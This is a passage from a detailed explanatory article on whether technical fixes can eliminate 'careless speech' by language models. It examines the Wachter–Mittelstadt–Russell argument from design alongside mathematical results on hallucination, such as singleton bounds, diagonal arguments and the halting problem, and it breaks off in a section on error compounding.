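# Can technical fixes eliminate careless speech by language models?

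## What careless speech is, and why it is said to follow from design

Careless speech is text from a language model that answers a factual question with apparent authority but is subtly false, one-sided, incomplete, overconfident or badly sourced. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute introduced the term in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They argue that it follows from how developers build these models, so engineering can reduce it but cannot eliminate it unless that approach changes. OpenAI's explanatory page *Why language models hallucinate* lists a similar claim as a common misconception. It says that hallucinations, which are plausible false statements produced by a model, are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The two sides disagree partly about facts,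 and partly because they want to eliminate different things and have different standards for what counts as eliminating them.

### How a chatbot is made and how it answers

A large language model is a program that uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred such picks. The text a user types to start the process is called the prompt.

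The weights come from training, which has several stages. It begins with pretraining: developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the model assigns that text a higher probability. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } -\log \hat{p}(x),$$

where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text $x$ from the training collection. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a word to which it gave 0.1 costs about 2.3. The formula has no term for truth. A false sentence and a true one with the same probability cost the same. Pretraining yields a base model, which has learned the distribution of its training text, that is, which sequences of words are common in which surroundings and which are rare.

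*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, names Wikipedia, Reddit, news articles, books, blogs and scientific papers as typical sources of that text. Most of it is non-authoritative data, meaning that nobody has checked it for truth. Machine learning researchers use "ground truth" in a narrower sense, for the reference answers against which they count a model's output as right or wrong. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) observes that the field typically defines ground truth by reference to a dataset. If the reference answer is mistaken, a correct output counts as an error.

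A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore follow pretraining with fine-tuning, which is any later training that changes the model's weights. They can train the model on example answers that people have written, or reward it for good output. The best-known reward method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards output with a high predicted score. People may prefer answers that are not true. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which the people comparing answers favoured assertive ones and ones that agreed with their existing beliefs.

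Other measures don't change the model's weights. With retrieval, the system fetches documents, often through a search engine, when a user asks a question, and gives them to the model to answer from. A guardrail is an instruction, filter or checker around the model that constrains or blocks its output. Examples include a standing instruction not to diagnose illnesses and a second program that compares each answer with its sources before the user sees it.

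Abstention means answering "I don't know", or leaving out a claim, when confidence is too low. It works only if confidence is informative. This is called calibration, and it means that the confidence a model states or implies matches the share of its answers that are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) borrow a comparison with weather forecasting in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but still cannot tell which of those days will be dry.

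### The definition

Wachter and colleagues define careless speech by its form and by its content, and a text has to satisfy both parts.

A response meets the form condition if it answers a factual prompt and users would take the response as authoritative, objective or correct. A prompt is factual if answering it requires factual information. This includes asking what year President Kennedy was assassinated, but also asking for the best way to cook a steak, since even an opinion about steak has to refer to real cooking techniques. The response need not claim to be authoritative, as long as an average user would reasonably read it as truthful. Factual claims made without any expression of doubt normally meet this standard.

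Developers can therefore stop an answer from being careless speech by repairing its content or by changing its form so that a reader no longer takes it as settled. A plain "I don't know" falls outside the definition. General warnings are much less effective. In 2023, ChatGPT carried a notice that it might give inaccurate information, but Wachter and colleagues regard such notices as easy to miss. They also leave the wording of each answer just as confident.

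As for content, the answer must have at least one of seven defects.

- Factual inaccuracy or invention. On 1 October 2023 a version of ChatGPT summarised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and included the claim that processing personal data requires explicit consent. Consent is only one of several legal grounds, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell point out in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023).
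- Unrepresentative sources. An answer about the nature of the self draws only on Western philosophers and presents their debate as the whole debate.
- Incompleteness. Every sentence is correct but vital context is missing, as when a reply gives the standard adult dose of a painkiller and omits that people with liver disease may need less.
- No sign of uncertainty. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available model, for the lead author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in the autumn. Wide variation between answers is one of the situations in which Wachter and colleagues expect an expression of doubt.
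- No references. An answer states how far a higher minimum wage reduces employment and names no study.
- References with no basis in the text they point to. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) how models add quotations from reputable publications to false reports of crimes. The quotations are inventions, and so are the articles from which they supposedly come.
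- Inaccurate summary of a cited text. In December 2023 a user's question to Bing's chatbot took for granted that Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had faced an indictment. He never had. The reply described a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, having mixed up facts about the two men.

An answer can be one-sided or incomplete, omit uncertainty, or lack references without containing a false sentence. Even a perfect detector of false statements would therefore miss these four of the seven defects.

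The definition is so broad that, read literally, it counts the bare reply "1963" to the question about Kennedy as careless speech, because the reply gives no source. Few people would call that a harm, and a developer could fix it by attaching a link. Other defects are hard to count because they depend on judgement, such as how much context is vital and which schools of thought deserve a mention. Wachter and colleagues concede that careless speech is not an objective concept and that observers can justifiably disagree about particular outputs. A percentage for "careless speech" as a whole would therefore mean little without a statement of which defects it covers and who judged them.

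### Hallucination, misinformation and bullshit

Hallucination is the closest concept to careless speech, but it covers only part of it. Hallucinations are false and usually fall under the first defect in the list, though fake references and distorted summaries are hallucinations too. Wachter and colleagues worry less about glaring hallucinations, which people notice, than about small errors that only an expert would catch. In one of their examples, ChatGPT gave Herbert Dixon, a retired American judge, the wrong number for a rule of judicial conduct and attributed a quotation to an official comment that did not contain it. Dixon wrote that he was unsure whether to call these errors invented facts or hallucinations, but they are careless speech either way.

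Some theoretical work defines "hallucination" without reference to whether a statement is true. *Innovation* builds on a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it outputs a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. It can repeat one of Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating, though its answer may well be careless speech. It also hallucinates if it outputs a truth missing from Wikipedia, even though this misinforms nobody. Applying theorems from this framework to the truth of what users read therefore requires a further argument.

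In the European Union's policy documents, Wachter and colleagues report, misinformation is false or misleading material that someone shares without meaning harm, such as a bad health tip passed on to relatives in good faith. Disinformation is material that someone spreads to deceive or to gain money or power, and that may harm the public. Both terms describe what people do with content. Careless speech fits neither well, because it arises when a system generates an answer, before anyone shares it, and no one need intend to deceive. A false answer becomes misinformation when a user forwards it in good faith, but an accurate answer that lacks a source is careless speech that will probably never become misinformation.

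The comparison with bullshit is more contested. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech meant to produce an effect by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it. Wachter and colleagues think the concept describes a model with no fine-tuning or guardrails quite well. They reject it for the products people use, because developers have constrained those products partly to make their answers true. Such systems are therefore "not solely producing bullshit". *The Polite Liar* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same stage of training. It argues that RLHF rewards polite fabrication over honest ignorance, so fine-tuning produces the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. Both readings can be right about different answers, because rewards can teach a model to avoid well-known falsehoods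 and also to sound sure about obscure ones. Whether rewards have these effects needs to be measured.

The political theorist Hyvönen had already used the phrase "careless speech" in 2018 for political talk that spreads confusion and halts democratic debate. Wachter and colleagues drop that element because they assume that AI companies want their products to be persuasive and helpful and don't want to wreck public debate.

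### The argument from design

Wachter and colleagues spread their reasoning over several pages. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Prediction favours statements that are frequent over statements that are true.
2. Nobody has checked the training text for truth in any consistent way.
3. Technical fixes come after the fact, and they reach only part of the problem.
4. A complete repair would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth against which to measure answers.

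No such body of truth exists, and they doubt anyone could create one. So careless speech persists as long as developers build models this way.

They call such a model an "incidental truth-teller" because its true statements result from probability and human feedback rather than from any requirement to be true. Russell called the apparent truthfulness of the output a "happy statistical accident" in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*. "Accident" here means that nothing guarantees the truth of an answer, though an incidental truth-teller could still be right 99.9% of the time.

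Premise 1 follows fairly directly from the loss function. Suppose a question comes up in ten training documents, of which seven give the same false answer and three give the true one. The loss is lowest when the model assigns the false answer a probability of 0.7. Software that always picks the most probable answer will output the false one every time, and software that samples according to the probabilities will do so about seven times in ten. Wachter and colleagues call this "common token bias". They expect models to do well on questions with one clear answer that appears often in the training text, and poorly on questions that are ambiguous, complex or quick to go out of date. But a model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt, so they depend on how often an answer appears in similar contexts. The same question can therefore get a different answer if the prompt reads like a medical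 textbook than if it reads like a forum post, and developers can exploit that.

The unchecked text of premise 2 adds to the problem because it contains jokes, fiction, opinions and errors as well as reliable information. Weidinger and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a model that represents such data faithfully should be expected to assign some probability to false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training document were correct, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too seldom for a model to learn them. Their standard example is the birthdays of obscure people. If they are right, the case against a base model does not depend on premise 2, and cleaning the training data would not be enough to eliminate the errors.

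The phrase "after the fact" in premise 3 supports the argument less than it seems to, because a proofreader also works after the fact and can, in principle, catch every error. The argument depends on whether the fixes are partial, which is an empirical question with a different answer for each fix. In 2023, Mittelstadt and colleagues gave specific reasons to think human feedback is a partial fix. Raters cannot judge the truth of answers beyond what they happen to know, so they end up judging rhetoric. Having lawyers rate legal answers helps only so far, because experts disagree, correct answers depend on context, and the software still picks its words partly by chance. As a side effect, once a model is reliable on everything users can easily check, they have less reason to doubt the rest.

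Premise 4 is the most ambitious step. Wachter and colleagues say full repair would involve a fixed corpus of accepted truths, a way to match every prompt to the right entry, and the removal of randomness from the output. The resulting system would produce true statements deterministically rather than incidentally. Their example of a system built on this idea is Cyc, a project from before the era of language models that tried to write down general knowledge as explicit rules.

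Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and compute 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything outside its list. It never outputs a falsehood, even though its database is far from complete. Avoiding false statements therefore requires correct information and a reliable rule for when not to answer, but not complete information. Such a limited system would have little use as a commercial chatbot, and it is an open question how often a general-purpose system could decline to answer before users found it a nuisance.

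The counterexample is less effective against the other defects. If a user asks for the causes of the First World War and the system does answer, somebody needs a standard for what a balanced and complete answer contains, and historians do not agree on one. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for falsehoods and strongest for one-sided and incomplete answers, roughly the reverse of how public debate treats them.

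Each step of the argument faces its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Question that decides it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction favours frequent statements over true ones | Do errors follow from prediction even under ideal conditions? | What mathematics proves about unavoidable errors |
| 2. Nobody has checked the training text | How many defects disappear when the text is better? | Unreliable training text, and what better text changes |
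| 3. Fixes come late and reach only part of the problem | Which defects does each fix remove, and which does it leave or add? | Fine-tuning on facts and on human approval; Retrieval: answering from fetched documents; Guardrails, detectors and checkers |
| 4. Complete repair needs an exhaustive, accepted body of truth | Can abstention replace missing knowledge? Does any agreed standard of balance exist? | Training models to say they do not know; One-sided and incomplete answers |
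| Conclusion: careless speech persists while the design does | Do measured rates fall, and how far? | Predictions that engineering will remove the problem, checked against measurements |

### "Inevitably" and "if"

Wachter and colleagues write in their main text that language models "inevitably produce careless speech due to their design". In a footnote, they make a weaker, conditional claim. They call the careless speech of current models a technological necessity that "cannot be fully solved or eliminated through technical fixes" as long as developers keep designing the systems to work "as text-prediction engines trained on non-authoritative data". This leaves open that a different design might avoid careless speech. The footnote's claim is the one worth testing, because the four premises support it and do not support a stronger one.

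The claim has a logical weakness, however. If a fix succeeded completely, a defender could reply that it must have changed the underlying design, so the claim's condition no longer holds and the claim has not been refuted. If every successful fix counts as a change of design, no result could refute the claim, and developers cannot use it to predict what will happen.

This can easily happen with current chatbots. Developers fine-tune them with rewards as well as training them to predict text, and many chatbots fetch documents rather than relying only on unchecked training text. Someone who counts these additions as changes of design must conclude that the footnote does not apply to ChatGPT. It would then apply only to base models, which few people consult for facts. Kalai and colleagues already accept that narrower claim, since they write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

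The claim is worth arguing about only if "design" is defined before anyone looks at results. The paper suggests a definition when it describes guardrails as constraints that providers impose on models from outside, and discusses fine-tuning and human feedback as ways of improving a system whose basic character stays the same. On that reading, the design is that the model acquired its basic abilities by learning to predict text, most of which nobody had checked. Everything that developers add later, including fine-tuning, abstention, retrieval and checkers, is a technical fix. A chatbot with all of these additions still meets the footnote's condition, and if it stopped producing careless speech, Wachter and colleagues would be wrong. A system that looks up every answer in a database has a different design, and so does a model trained only on verified text. Partial cleaning of the training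 text is a borderline case, best treated as a fix as long as most of the text remains unchecked.

This scheme does not cover changes in how people use a model. For example, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended in 2023 that scientists use models only to convert vetted text from one form to another. This would restrict what scientists ask a model without changing its design.

Opponents can make their position just as impossible to refute. If they treat every remaining error as one that engineers will eventually fix, no error can count against their optimistic view. Both sides need to state in advance what result would change their minds, which requires agreeing on what "eliminated" means.

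### Three meanings of "eliminated"

In the strictest sense, careless speech is eliminated only if it never occurs, for any prompt. Wachter and colleagues deny that fixes can succeed in this sense, as the words "fully solved" indicate. OpenAI uses the same sense when it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, but its claim covers only false statements and relies on models abstaining. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. The two statements are consistent, since a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and declines the rest has 80% accuracy and no hallucinations. "Never" is hardly a usable standard for one-sidedness and incompleteness, because reasonable judges will disagree about individual answers.

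Engineers more often mean that the problem occurs below some chosen rate, as they would for faulty brakes or lost parcels. That rate depends on whether they count claims or answers. If one factual claim in a thousand is wrong and an answer contains twenty claims, about 2% of answers contain an error, assuming errors are independent. A service that returns a hundred million such answers a day would deliver about two million flawed ones daily. Whether that is negligible depends on whether the subject is film trivia or drug interactions, and on which prompts were tested. Wachter and colleagues do not object to elimination in this sense as a goal, and they propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech.

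Under the third meaning, careless speech is gone when it occurs no more often in a model's answers than in a careful expert's work. Textbooks contain mistakes, and specialists leave out references and overstate their certainty. This standard is attractive because careful experts already meet it. Testing it is laborious, since someone has to put the same questions to experts under realistic conditions and judge both sets of answers without knowing which is which. Equal rates also would not necessarily mean equal harm. Experts make different mistakes, and their colleagues correct many of them, whereas one widely used model can give the same mistake or one-sided account to everyone who asks. Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm that builds up this way as knowledge becomes more uniform over time, which a comparison of error rates per answer would not detect.

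## What mathematics proves about unavoidable errors

Some researchers have proved that language models must hallucinate, and others have proved that hallucination can be reduced to almost nothing. These proofs are compatible because they cover different systems and define hallucination differently. Nearly all of them concern false output, so they have little bearing on answers that are one-sided, incomplete or unsourced. Kalai and colleagues' statistical result is the most relevant to the argument from design, because it concerns whether pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none.

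### Producing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. A base model assigns probability to texts in both sets, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to $\mathcal{E}$. A program can easily achieve an error rate of zero by always outputting "I don't know" or by repeating random training documents. But neither method approximates the distribution of the training text, which is the goal of pretraining. The theorem applies to models that approximate this distribution from a finite sample.

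The proof goes through a simpler task called Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of texts. Half are valid and occur in the pile as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each text as valid or not. Any language model can do this job: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong labels, then

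$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The bound holds because both kinds of labelling mistake correspond to errors in generated text. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must give that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which counts towards err. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also places about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most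 $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of text makes up only half of the texts being classified.

Producing valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it, apart from the two correction terms. This is useful because researchers have studied the causes of misclassification for decades. Spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so base models seldom misspell. Other errors occur because the model is too weak for the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the sentence began with "She" or "He". On an even mix of the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. A better model removes such errors. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1,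 which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counts reliably.

In the derivation, the pressure toward error comes from fitting a distribution of text, not from predicting the next word. The theorem would apply equally to a model that produced whole pages at once, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on "next-word pretraining", but its main theorem still holds for any language model. Critics who blame the word-by-word method therefore identify the cause too narrowly, since a developer who abandoned that method could still face the same bound.

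### Facts that appear only once

The theorem applies most strongly to facts that follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts that goes back to Kalai and Vempala. A model can learn arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, only from observation, while systematic facts follow from rules. Kalai and colleagues represent arbitrary facts by giving each question one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text contains either that answer or "I don't know".

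A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. An estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to approximate the probability that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the examples are singletons, about a fifth of further examples would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gives. The bound uses singletons only to estimate how much lies outside the training text, so it holds even if the model remembers all of them.

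For such missing facts, no training method can help. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves this with a neat trick. Since the training text holds no information about the missing answers, one may as well imagine someone drawing them at random after training has finished. The resulting bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

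$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{w} - m(N) - \delta , \qquad \text{with } m(N) = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} ,$$

where $w$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. Take a collection of $N = 10^8$ birthday statements, 20% of them singletons, and a perfectly calibrated model with $\delta = 0$. The second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so

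$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 0.200 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18 .$$

At least 18% of the model's output on birthdays is false. With $N = 10^6$ and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the minimum is negative, so it no longer implies that any output is false. The minimum falls because the third term is a safety margin for chance variation in the sample, which is wider in small samples. This does not show that smaller collections produce more truthful models.

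Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with 20% of birthday *facts* appearing once, but their definition divides the number of such facts by the number of training *examples*. If twenty people's birthdays appear once each and eighty people's appear ten times each, 20% of the facts appear only once, but they make up only 2.4% of the 820 examples. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training distribution, so users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors than the bound suggests, and users who ask about Einstein would see fewer.

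The bound is close to the best possible one for calibrated models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already shown that a calibrated model can hallucinate at a rate near the share of facts seen once. The algorithm in the later supplement achieves this with questions and abstentions included. It memorises every answer in the training text. For a question with no answer there, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears for the question in the distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

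This algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A model that matches the distribution of that text says "I don't know" as often as the writers did, and they said it when they themselves lacked the answer. An obituary writer, for example, usually knows the date of birth and has no reason to say it. Kalai and colleagues report that their analysis contradicts what they call a natural conjecture, that removing errors and including abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

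### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 statements listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% figure is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

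They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated more when the training data contained less repetition. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples more often than they would naturally occur. In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

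The GPT-2 models improved much less. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%, while late repetition increased them. These results are more relevant to current chatbots, most of which share GPT-2's general design. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong.

These experiments support the predicted direction and show that miscalibration can reduce false output, but they didn't measure a singleton rate in the text used to pretrain a commercial model. The work also wasn't independent of the theorists. The article thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and it lists reviewers whose initials and employers match theirs.

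### Why the bound applies to base models

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but receive only 50% of the model's probability. Raising their probabilities slightly, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the cross-entropy loss. The size of the loss's slope under this adjustment equals $\delta$, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta = 0$. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

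Fine-tuning has no such tie to the training distribution. If a model only ever outputs "I don't know", and this phrase makes up 1% of the training distribution, the model's $\delta$ is 0.99. The lower bound is then below zero, so it allows the model's error rate of zero. The bound allows the database-and-calculator system described earlier for the same reason. The claim that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models is based on this.

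Strictly, whether the bound applies depends on calibration, so a badly calibrated base model could escape it, and fine-tuning that left a model calibrated would not be enough to do so. Escaping the bound does not in itself make a model accurate. A model that gives everyone's birthday as 1 January has a very large $\delta$ and is nearly always wrong. Fine-tuning has to move the model away from its training distribution and towards declining to answer where it would otherwise guess, but most tests reward guessing.

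The option to decline is essential. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no "I don't know" option, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate that has no calibration term. If a model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, and each question has four options, its error rate is at least 75%, the same as random guessing. Fine-tuning cannot lower that rate without supplying information.

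Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" in a special sense. When they write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, they mean that the output of these models should not reproduce the frequencies of their training text. A chatbot whose confidence is accurate, and which declines to answer whenever that confidence is low, can have a large $\delta$ and still be well calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense.

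*Innovation* proves that, under two assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. The theorem assumes that true statements are extremely rare among all possible ones, and that every statement outside the training text is equally likely to be true. If a model puts any probability on statements absent from its training text, almost all of that probability then falls on falsehoods. The model will therefore, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't change this as long as the model goes beyond that text.

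The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which rules out learning any rule. Under that assumption, even after a thousand correct sums, "14 + 9 = 23" and "14 + 9 = 31" would count as equally credible. This is absurd for arithmetic, but the assumption is reasonable for facts such as strangers' birthdays, which no rule predicts. The theorem therefore supports a limited conclusion: to avoid falsehoods about arbitrary facts, a model must keep to what it has been given or decline to answer.

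### A truth built to contradict the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much more general claim, with a proof that covers every language model a computer can run, whatever its architecture, training data or prompting. The proof relies on the diagonal argument Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

We can list all the models, including every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and all possible prompts as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. We then define the correct answer to each prompt $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ outputs. This gives a function $f$ with one correct answer for every prompt, and each model disagrees with it at least once. If we instead choose the correct answer to $s_i$ to differ from the outputs of all the models $h_0$ to $h_i$, then each model $h_i$ is wrong on $s_i$ and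 every later prompt, so every model makes infinitely many errors.

The mathematics is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The proof shows that for any such list of models there is some truth that all of them get wrong. It does not show that they get wrong the truth about birthdays, medicines or court rulings, because those facts were not chosen to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. They are partly right, since a user can type in a program and ask for its output, and some programs need more computation than a chatbot can perform. But the honest reply in that case is "I can't work this out", which counts as a hallucination in the proof because $f$ allows only one correct output. The proof therefore rules out a model that can answer everything, but not a model that never misleads.

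Undecidable problems raise the same difficulty. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. Any model that must reply yes or no is therefore wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce the algorithm that Turing proved impossible. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible, but their theorem applies only to models that must answer yes or no. A system that runs the program for an hour, says "yes" if it has stopped and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes a false statement.

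*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument but disputes its importance. An infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send the first prompt on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. All the prompts after the twentieth, though infinite in number, together come up about once in a million times, so a model that failed on all of them would still seem almost perfect.

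Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution of prompts and any rule about which answers are acceptable, there is a training procedure that pushes the probability of hallucination below any chosen level. The procedure needs enough training examples, each pairing a prompt from the same distribution as users' prompts with an acceptable answer. It memorises these pairs and returns an empty reply to everything else. Even if nearly all prompts were at most twenty characters long, in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, their formula would require more than $10^{30}$ examples. They use the procedure only to show that practical failures must come from the data or the algorithm, and not from the limit established by the diagonal argument.

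This reply answers the diagonal argument but does little to refute Wachter and colleagues, who object that nobody has checked the training text. Suzuki and colleagues note that their result essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each question in the training text is acceptable, even when some answers are not. This requirement is weaker, but web text will not meet it on questions that attract popular misconceptions.

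The positive theorem is also compatible with the singleton bound. If the distribution of questions stays fixed while the training set grows without limit, the singleton rate goes to zero, and so does the minimum error rate that the bound guarantees. But a real model learns from a finite training set, in which many facts appear once or not at all.

### Unfamiliar situations and the full range of answers

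The positive theorem assumes that users' questions resemble those in training. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, denies that this holds for systems meant to handle unforeseen tasks in a changing world. He divides hallucinations into two types. In the first, the model contradicts its training data, and further training can correct the mistake. In the second, the model extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails. No finite amount of experience can rule out the second type, just as a turkey fed every morning cannot foresee the day of its slaughter.

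Xu does not accept abstention as a solution, because a system that declined every question not already answered in its records would be useless. For example, if it has the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to double 1. A separate error detector doesn't solve the problem either, since it also has to judge cases that are new to it.

This is an old philosophical argument about induction, supported by the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best across all possible problems. The argument doesn't yield an error rate. It also applies to human experts, who generalise from finite experience too, so it gives no reason to think that models must do worse than they do. Xu does not count outdated knowledge as hallucination, but an answer that confidently gives a country's former capital as its current one would still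 be careless speech.

Another line of theory shows that caution involves a trade-off. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees only valid examples of an unknown language and gets no feedback on its errors. According to *Innovation*, classical results had shown that such a learner cannot, in general, identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which it generates only new, valid strings.

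Avoiding invalid output can mean leaving out valid output too. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the hidden rule is either "multiples of 2" or "multiples of 4". A cautious learner can output 16 and 20, which are valid under both rules, but if the rule is "multiples of 2", it leaves out 14 and 18. According to Kalai and colleagues, work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and co-authors shows more generally that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output.

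This trade-off complicates efforts to fix careless speech, because narrowness can also be a defect. A model that repeats only the safest statements about a disputed subject may say nothing false and still leave out whole schools of thought. The theorem covers the range of strings a model can produce, not balance within one answer, so it applies here only by analogy. Still, the analogy suggests why a fix for falsehood could make other defects worse.

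The negative results differ in the systems they cover and in the meaning of "eliminated" they exclude.

| Result | Systems it covers | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Calibrated models with finite training text, chiefly base models | "Never", any rate below the bound, and parity with an expert who admits ignorance | Models that decline when they lack a fact |
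| Statements outside the training text (*Innovation*) | All models that produce such statements | "Never", where unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Facts that follow from rules |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | All computable models | "Never", if truth can be any computable function and declining is an error | How often errors occur in use |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | Computable models that must answer yes or no | "Never" | Models that may decline |
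| Open world (Bowen Xu) | All learners that generalise | "Never", by argument and not by theorem | Low rates and parity with experts |
| Validity against breadth | Models that must cover all valid output | "Never", for broad classes of languages | Models with a narrower range |

The database-and-calculator system is a good test of these results. It avoids the singleton bound by being miscalibrated, the halting theorem by declining to answer, and the breadth result by covering very little. Bowen Xu would reply that it hardly generalises. The diagonal argument does apply to it, but counts almost all of its honest refusals as hallucinations, which reflects the argument's definition of hallucination more than a fault in the system. No theorem in the table shows that a system allowed to decline must sometimes state a falsehood, or that a system as broad as a commercial chatbot can avoid doing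 so while remaining useful.

### Do errors compound from token to token?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, has popularised a simpler argument. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, independently of the other tokens, and that the answer can never recover. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

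$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n ,$$

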